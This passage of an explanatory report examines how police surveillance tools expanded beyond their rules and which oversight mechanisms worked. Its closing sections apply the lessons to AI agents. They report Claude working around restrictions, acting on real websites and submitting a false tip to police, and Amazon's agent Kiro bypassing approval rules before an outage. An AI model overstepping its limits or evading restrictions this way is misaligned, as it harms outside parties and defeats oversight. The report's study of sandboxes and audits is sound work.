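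New York City has tightened its rules. In 2023 the NYPD introduced five technologies without writing a new policy for any of them, although it added to existing policies for four, according to the NYC Department of Investigation's *Eleventh Annual Report* (2025). The city council amended the law in 2025, and the NYPD revised all its surveillance policies in February 2026. The Department of Investigation's *Twelfth Annual Report* (2026) reports that the NYPD had accepted a recommendation to check periodically whether its facial recognition unit follows the rules, but had not yet implemented it.

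The New York City Council's *Local Law 55 of 2025* (2025) also requires the police to publish an annual audit of facial recognition. The audit must include the total number of requests, which few departments record, as well as the number of possible matches and the types of crime involved. The required figures do not include the number of uses that broke the rules.

### Per search, per agency or per rule

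The partner searches of San Francisco's plate data can look trivial or serious, depending on the measure. The police put the 299 searches at 0.005% of the total, which implies about six million searches in a year. All 299 came through one agency, or 0.3% of the 319 with access. But they breached the state's ban on outside access for about a year. The table gives the same three measures for two other cases.

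| Count | San Francisco's improper partner searches | Plate searches about protests | Arrests after a face match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per use | 299 of about 6 million searches (0.005%) | Hundreds of more than 12 million searches (under 0.01%) | Unknown |
| Per agency | 1 of 319 agencies with access (0.3%) | More than 50 of about 3,900 agencies (1.3%) | 15 of 23 departments with usable records (65%) |
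| Per rule | One state law, which the searches breached for about a year | Unknown, because nobody has counted the agencies with a rule | Probably at least 8 departments broke their own rule |

The share of agencies that ran protest-related searches depends on which protests are counted. It is 1.3% by EFF's count but 0.5% by Flock's, which covers only the No Kings rallies. Both denominators include agencies in towns that may have had no protest to police. Neither figure measures how often agencies broke rules, since only some had a policy against monitoring protests.

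Dividing by a very large number of searches can also hide a practice that is common in one department. Buford's 375 school residency searches would be about 0.003% of a national total of 12 million, but they made up more than half of the plate searches by the district's police. Automated searches inflate the total further. If many of San Francisco's six million searches were automated, as most of those in Redwood City's log must have been, improper searches made up a larger share of the searches that people chose to run than of the total.

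The rate of violations per search describes ordinary use, and it will be very low wherever computers run most of the searches. Someone deciding whether to rely on a rule needs to know what share of the agencies bound by it broke it. The Washington Post's study comes closest to measuring that share, but it doesn't include the number of departments that had a rule.

### Breaches that nobody found

All these rates leave out undetected violations. The observed rate equals the true rate multiplied by the share of violations that are detected, and nobody knows that share. If San Francisco's audit caught one improper search in 20, for example, the true rate would be 0.1% instead of the observed 0.005%.

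EFF's logs could contain many more protest searches than the hundreds EFF found. If one in a thousand of the roughly 2.4 million searches with vague reasons concerned a protest, there would be about 2,400 more.

Uneven detection also makes agencies that check for violations look worse than those that don't. San Francisco has 299 known violations because its staff checked the log. The California State Auditor reviewed the four agencies' internal affairs files from 2016 onward and found no cases of plate reader misuse, but she did not take this as proof that none had occurred, because the agencies had not been auditing searches. In a ranking by known violations, all four would still look better than San Francisco.

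### Rules and practice in each case

Police in London and Chula Vista seem to have mostly followed their rules, but those rules allowed nearly everything the police wanted to do, apart from London's limits on cameras at public events. In San Francisco, New Orleans and Amazon's cloud business, people or software went past narrower limits. These cases are too few to show that narrow rules fail more often, and breaches of narrow rules are also easier to recognise. Still, they are a good reason to check what a rule forbids before treating compliance as a sign of restraint.

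| Case | Written rule | Was it specific? | Did practice stay within it? | How anyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face matches in US policing | Officers must corroborate a match before an arrest | Often unclear about what counts as corroboration | Not in most of the 15 departments with uncorroborated arrests | Records that police gave to reporters |
| Purposes of plate searches | Officers must enter a reason; some agencies forbid monitoring protests | No for the reason, since one word was enough | Often, because the rules forbade little; some protest searches probably broke department policy | Reasons that officers typed into the logs |
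| Outside access to San Francisco's plate data | State law bars sharing with federal and out-of-state agencies | Yes | No | A local news investigation and the department's own audit |
| Face alerts in New Orleans | Police may not use facial recognition for surveillance | Yes, though it did not mention private networks | No | A newspaper's records requests and interviews |
| Live facial recognition in London | The 2024 policy limits whom the police may look for and where | Detailed but broad | Apparently, though the High Court did not decide this | Mainly the Met's own figures |
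| Drones in Chula Vista | Drones respond to calls and do not patrol | Clear about patrols, broad about calls | Probably, but about one flight in ten had no public explanation | Published flight data and videos that a court released |
| Claude Code's bypass mode | Anthropic recommends it only in isolated environments | Yes, but it is only advice | Unknown | Anthropic reports how many sessions use the mode, but not how many are isolated |
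| Amazon's agent Kiro | Two people must approve changes to live systems | Yes for engineers; it apparently did not anticipate agents | No | Press reports about an outage |

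## Which oversight mechanisms held

Technical blocks prevented more scope expansion in these cases than any other mechanism, but only where the software could check a limit without relying on the user's statements. Audits, journalists and campaigners detected most of the expansions that became known, usually after months, while official reports to city councils detected none.

The table ranks the mechanisms from most to least effective. The order is approximate because it rests on a handful of cases, and it probably undervalues deterrence, since an officer who decides against a search leaves no record.

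| Mechanism | Prevented | Detected | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical blocks | Storage of old plate images at three California agencies | Nothing | Direct out-of-state access to San Francisco's plate data |
| Ending the contract | New searches of a city's own cameras | Nothing | All outside access in Mountain View |
| Audits by someone able to cut access | Nothing known | 299 partner searches in San Francisco | The partner's access |
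| Press | Nothing known | Face alerts in New Orleans | Alerts to city officers, but not the scanning |
| Surveillance ordinances | Plate readers in Somerville, Massachusetts | Nothing known | Nothing known |
| Courts | Little | Little | Vague watchlist rules in South Wales |
| Logs open to outsiders | Nothing known | Searches about school residency and protests | Little |
| Approval of single actions | Arrests after false face alerts in London | Little | Nothing |
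| Stated-reason fields | Nothing known | Nothing, unless someone read the log | Nothing |
| Reporting duties | Nothing known | Nothing | Nothing |
| Warrants for plate searches | Largely untried | Largely untried | Largely untried |

### Technical blocks and audits

After Flock disabled its nationwide search for California agencies, none of the outside agencies in San Francisco's audit had logged in directly. The search filter Flock introduced in June 2025 was much weaker, because officers got past it by typing "investigation". Software can check a login or the age of a photograph, but it must rely on the officer to state the purpose of a search.

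A block also fails if someone can remove it unannounced. Mountain View's police had required approval for every agency, but Flock's statewide setting bypassed this. More than 250 agencies then ran about 600,000 unauthorized searches, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), a letter from a civilian oversight body in another California city. Flock's proposed contract with Berkeley would let the company make any upgrade it considers necessary to stay competitive, without the city's consent. The board blames this power for the unannounced change in Mountain View.

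San Francisco's audit of its partners' searches was the most successful, because the police chief could cut off the partner as soon as he saw the results. Fresno's was the clearest failure, because the sergeant responsible for audits didn't know they were part of the job. An audit needs a named person who knows it is their job and someone with the power to close an account.

The Berkeley board wants audits at least monthly. That would shorten the delay, but San Francisco's auditors would have had to find about 25 improper searches among half a million each month. They would have needed software to flag the names of federal and out-of-state agencies, and they would have had to rely on analysts to enter those names truthfully.

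### Logs, journalists and courts

EFF discovered from search logs that Buford's school police were checking where families lived, but the district defended the practice. One in ten flights in Chula Vista's published data had no public explanation, so the data could not show whether the police had kept their promise. Open logs work best when the entries are specific enough to compare with a rule, and they still depend on an official willing to act.

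In New Orleans, the police stopped the face alerts within about two months of The Washington Post's first records requests. WIRED's investigation in Chula Vista had no visible effect on the flights. New Orleans had plainly prohibited such alerts, and the superintendent alone could order them stopped. Chula Vista's rule allowed a flight for almost any call, so its police had no clear breach to correct.

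Courts have been better at rejecting vague rules than at narrowing broad ones. After the 2020 ruling against South Wales Police, the Met wrote a detailed policy that still allowed a great deal, and the High Court upheld it. Fidler (2020) writes in *Local Police Surveillance and the Administrative Fourth Amendment* that judges rule on the facts of one case, not on a whole surveillance program. American courts took about ten years to settle how the law applies to "stingrays", devices that imitate phone masts to locate phones.

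### Reports, reasons and approvals

Chula Vista's annual equipment reports helped journalists compare police agencies, which is about the best result any reporting requirement achieved in these cases. The New Orleans reports had the worst result because they left out the automatic alerts. Reports can reveal expansion only if they count what the system did, including uses that nobody requested.

The "reason" field in a plate search is useful only if someone checks the entry against another record. Buford's "RV" entries gave outsiders a clue, while nonsense entries in Norfolk had no consequences. Flock's new case codes should make checking easier.

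Approval of individual actions worked best in London, where officers compared two photographs after each alert and none of the ten false alerts in the Met's first annual report led to an arrest. It worked worst in Anthropic's experiment, where paid testers blocked fewer than one in seven clearly dangerous commands. The London officers had few alerts to check and something concrete to compare, but reviewers may still skip the comparison. After a fatal crash in Florida, investigators used Flock to find a similar car and charged its driver, Lindsey Isaacs. She spent 13 days in jail before a second team noticed that her car didn't have a scratch on it, according to the R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026).

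### Local surveillance ordinances

More than 20 American jurisdictions have passed surveillance ordinances, most of which require the police to get elected officials' approval before acquiring or using new surveillance tools. Fidler compared the 14 that existed in August 2020, in Santa Clara County and 13 cities, including Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco. All but New York's required approval from the council or a similar body. The police usually had to submit a policy for using a tool and explain how it works and where and when they would use it.

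Fidler describes Oakland's ordinance as a gold standard. A city department must go to a privacy commission before it seeks money for a new tool or changes how it uses an existing one. The commission makes a recommendation, and the council decides at a public hearing. The department then reports on the tool every year. Requiring approval for a change of use addresses scope expansion directly. Under such a rule, Buford's police would probably have needed permission before they started checking families' addresses.

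The police still draft their own rules under these ordinances, although the council can reject them. Only four of the 14 explicitly banned nondisclosure agreements with vendors. These agreements can keep the people who have to approve a tool from learning how it works. Nine gave residents some right to sue if the city broke the ordinance.

Evidence about the results of surveillance ordinances is thin but mildly encouraging. *New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021) found that early compliance seemed to give the public more insight into what technology the police were using. In Somerville, the police withdrew requests for plate readers and video analysis software because the council objected, according to *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances* by the campaign group Restore the Fourth. The group also says that San Francisco's police avoided their city's ordinance by working with private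 businesses to watch Black Lives Matter protests. Cities that pass such laws are probably already more sceptical of surveillance, so the ordinance may be only part of the reason for an outcome like Somerville's.

Ordinances seem to control purchases better than they control later changes in settings. San Francisco and Palo Alto had both passed ordinances years before their police joined Flock's network, and outside agencies gained access anyway. Oakland approved its Flock contract only after a contested vote and significant amendments, but the city faces a lawsuit alleging millions of unauthorized searches by outside agencies.

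The Berkeley Police Accountability Board received Flock's proposed contract less than 27 hours before its meeting but still found important terms that the police had not disclosed in their reports. One capped Flock's liability at about a year's fees, however serious a data breach was. The board also pointed out that the city had assessed plate readers, fixed cameras and drones separately. As far as the board knew, nobody had assessed them combined on a single platform, where they could identify a car, pull up nearby video and send a drone after it.

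### The case for warrants

A warrant requirement would let a judge, instead of the officer, decide whether a license plate search is justified. Schwartz and Cao (2026), in *Require Police to Get a Warrant to Search ALPR Data*, argue on EFF's behalf that many searches lack both probable cause (good reason to expect evidence of a crime) and a specific target. A judge would have no grounds to approve a check on a job applicant, and an officer tracking a former partner would have to lie in a court application. Warrants would do less to limit access by outside agencies, because many of those that obtained San Francisco's data through a partner were investigating serious crimes and might well have shown probable cause.

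Flock's policy director, Andrea Korb, said warrants would burden officers and make the system much less effective, according to TechSpot's *Flock backs state rules for its license plate cameras* (2026). She supports independent audits instead. Emily Grimmius of the Libertas Institute, who is working on a warrant bill in Utah, objected that audits find violations only after they happen, while warrants could prevent them. Her bill would exempt emergencies.

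The burden on judges would be heavy if police kept searching at the present rate. EFF found that San Jose's police had logged more than 261,000 searches in a little over a year, or nearly 700 a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing that many applications would take judges more than 110 hours a day. Police would have to search much less, which is partly what the critics want. Schwartz and Cao's proposal covers only stored records, so police could still receive live alerts about stolen cars. But judges who had to approve requests in bulk might stop reading them closely, much as Claude Code's users did.

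Support for warrants extends beyond civil liberties groups. *License Plate Reader Searches Should Require a Warrant* (Wheeler, 2026) was written by a crime analyst who regularly works with police departments and served as an expert witness for the residents suing Norfolk.

### How courts have ruled on plate searches

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, so the courts first have to decide whether looking up a car's past movements is a search. In United States v. Knotts (1983), the Supreme Court held that drivers generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads. It left open whether "dragnet type" surveillance might be different. In Carpenter (2018), it ruled that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's historical phone locations. In Chatrie (June 2026), it ruled that police also conduct a search when they ask Google which phones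 had been in a particular area.

Nearly every court to consider plate readers before October 2026 had sided with the police (MacLean and Zwillinger, *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment*, 2026). In January, a federal judge found that Norfolk's cameras did not capture all of a driver's movements, but added that such systems could become unconstitutional "someday" (Bloomberg Law, *Court Finds Norfolk's License Plate Cameras Are Constitutional*, 2026). In August, a California judge tentatively accepted San Jose's argument that its 500 plate readers are like ordinary surveillance cameras (KTVU, *Judge issues tentative ruling in San Jose ALPR suit*).

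United States v. Kyle, decided in Oklahoma on October 1, had the opposite outcome. A sheriff's deputy noticed a car with a California plate and searched for it in Flock's database. He found more than 50 sightings in several states over about a month, and a search of the car turned up 91 pounds of methamphetamine. Judge Sara Hill excluded the evidence. She described the conditions for function creep well when she objected that police could catalogue people's movements and use the information "for any purpose whenever convenient" (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*).

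The decision doesn't bind other courts. Hill also found that the deputy had improperly prolonged the traffic stop, so the evidence might have been inadmissible anyway. MacLean and Zwillinger point out that Hill was considering a month of records from several states, and that a narrower search might be lawful. Flock's shorter default retention period could therefore make its system both less intrusive and easier to defend in court.

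In November a federal judge in Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning. He described Flock's records as snapshots of a car on a public road and refused to speculate about what the system might become (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). A court in Ohio has also ruled that police don't need a warrant (Frank, 2026, *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants For Flock Camera*).

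Legal commentators disagree about the trend. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, concludes from recent cases that plate readers are unconstitutional, but according to Reason (2026), challenges still face long odds. Most rulings favour the police, though some of these, including Norfolk's, came before Chatrie. Appeals are pending in three federal circuits, whose decisions will matter more than another trial judge's.

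Even if the appeals courts follow Hill, excluding evidence helps only people the police charge. Buford's parents and the women officers tracked had no criminal trial in which a judge could exclude evidence from the searches. The remedy also deprives prosecutors of evidence, and in Kyle they lost the evidence in a large drug case.

### Ending the contract

Cancelling a contract can end every use of a city's cameras at once, and many places did this in 2026. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) cites a count by the group Secure Justice of more than 90 cities and counties that terminated Flock contracts in August alone, and more than 200 since 2021. TechSpot (2026) quotes a count of 165 cancellations in almost the first eight months of the year. EFF found at least 23 jurisdictions that ended or rejected Flock programs in 2025. These totals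 aren't directly comparable because trackers differ on whether to include rejected proposals and other vendors.

Florida's transport department also barred all plate readers from state highways on August 31, and Texas's governor stopped state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. But the network may still be growing. Flock says new city partnerships have outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one this year, though it has not disclosed how many it has added.

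Mountain View is the clearest success. Its police chief shut down all 30 cameras, and the council voted unanimously to end the contract three weeks later. Denver dropped Flock and gave a plate reader contract to Axon, according to Breached.Company (2026). Changing vendors may fix a problem with one company's settings, but it doesn't by itself limit what police may search for. Los Angeles announced in July that it would not renew with Flock because of a dispute over data ownership, but was still negotiating with the company in September.

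A city also needs a way out of the contract and control over the equipment. Berkeley's proposed agreement would let the city leave early only if Flock committed a material breach and failed to fix it within 30 days, or went out of business. Reason reports that Elgin Community College in Illinois tried to cancel and tied garbage bags over its cameras, but Flock refused and its technicians cut the bags down. In Dayton, Minnesota, two cameras reappeared after the city had cancelled and told the company not to complete any work orders. Residents spotted them, and the city sent police to remove them.

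Cancelling the contract ends useful searches as well as abusive ones, and cameras in neighbouring towns still record the city's drivers. Cancellation is a strong remedy for a city that no longer trusts its vendor, but it gives up a lot if the aim is only to stop a few officers from checking on job applicants.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

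The purpose stays the same, but the AI gets more weight in decisions at each stage. This expansion is formal and unusually open, because the state approved the schedule while it could still easily refuse. Claude Code's users, by contrast, loosened their own checks without a schedule.

The thresholds count patients, though, and reaching them doesn't show that the system is safe. If physicians found no dangerous prescription among the first 100, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 without one, it could still be about 0.6%. Those figures assume that physicians notice every error. The later sample would have to be fairly large to detect a decline. If one prescription in 100 were wrong, a weekly sample of 20 would contain no errors in about four weeks out of five.

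Utah would need triggers that narrow the pilot again. A serious error could bring back physician approval of every prescription. A new version of the AI, or a new drug on the list, could restart the count, because the first 500 patients would be evidence only about the old version or list. Someone other than Nolla should be able to order these changes, since the company saves money when physicians review less. Officials could also end the whole pilot, but they might hesitate to do that over one bad prescription.

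### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reports that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic withdrew the access even though it considered the impact minimal.

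Claude's actions were a failure of control, because nobody had widened its limits. Anthropic responded by restricting what Claude could reach, which protects outside websites even if Claude ignores its instructions again. The company could do this quickly because it controlled both Claude and the connection, and no customer depended on the evaluations. However, tests without live websites may reveal less about how Claude behaves on them.

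Detection was slower. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The suspension also covers only evaluations, although some of the unintended actions happened during Anthropic's ordinary internal use. Whether the suspension lasts will depend on what Anthropic requires before it restores access.

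### Police mechanisms that work for agents

Technical blocks transfer best from police technology to AI agents. A sandbox can keep an agent away from a live database whatever the agent tries to do, and expiring permissions limit how long a mistake can do damage. As with plate readers, a block is weaker if the person it restricts can remove it, and programmers often can on their own laptops.

Agents also have a better equivalent of the field where police officers type their reason for a plate search. Claude Code's classifier ignores the agent's explanations. A similar check on plate searches would compare each search with the case file and ignore the reason the officer typed. The classifier can also replace much of the approval of individual actions, but it can't replace the user's chance to notice a misunderstanding.

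Inside companies, audits work when the auditor can cut off an agent's access. Anthropic can suspend its own agents' access, and an organisation's administrators can disable Claude Code's auto mode. A freelance programmer usually has no independent auditor. Outsiders can check even less, because company logs are generally private. Journalists can still expose a failure that causes visible damage, as they did with Amazon's Kiro.

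Most agents have no equivalent of Oakland's vote on each new use. The closest is Zhang and Zhang's proposed ceiling, which only the user can raise. It is easier to stop using an agent than to stop using cameras, since a company can do it in minutes. But the company also has to revoke the agent's access tokens, which may otherwise keep working afterward.
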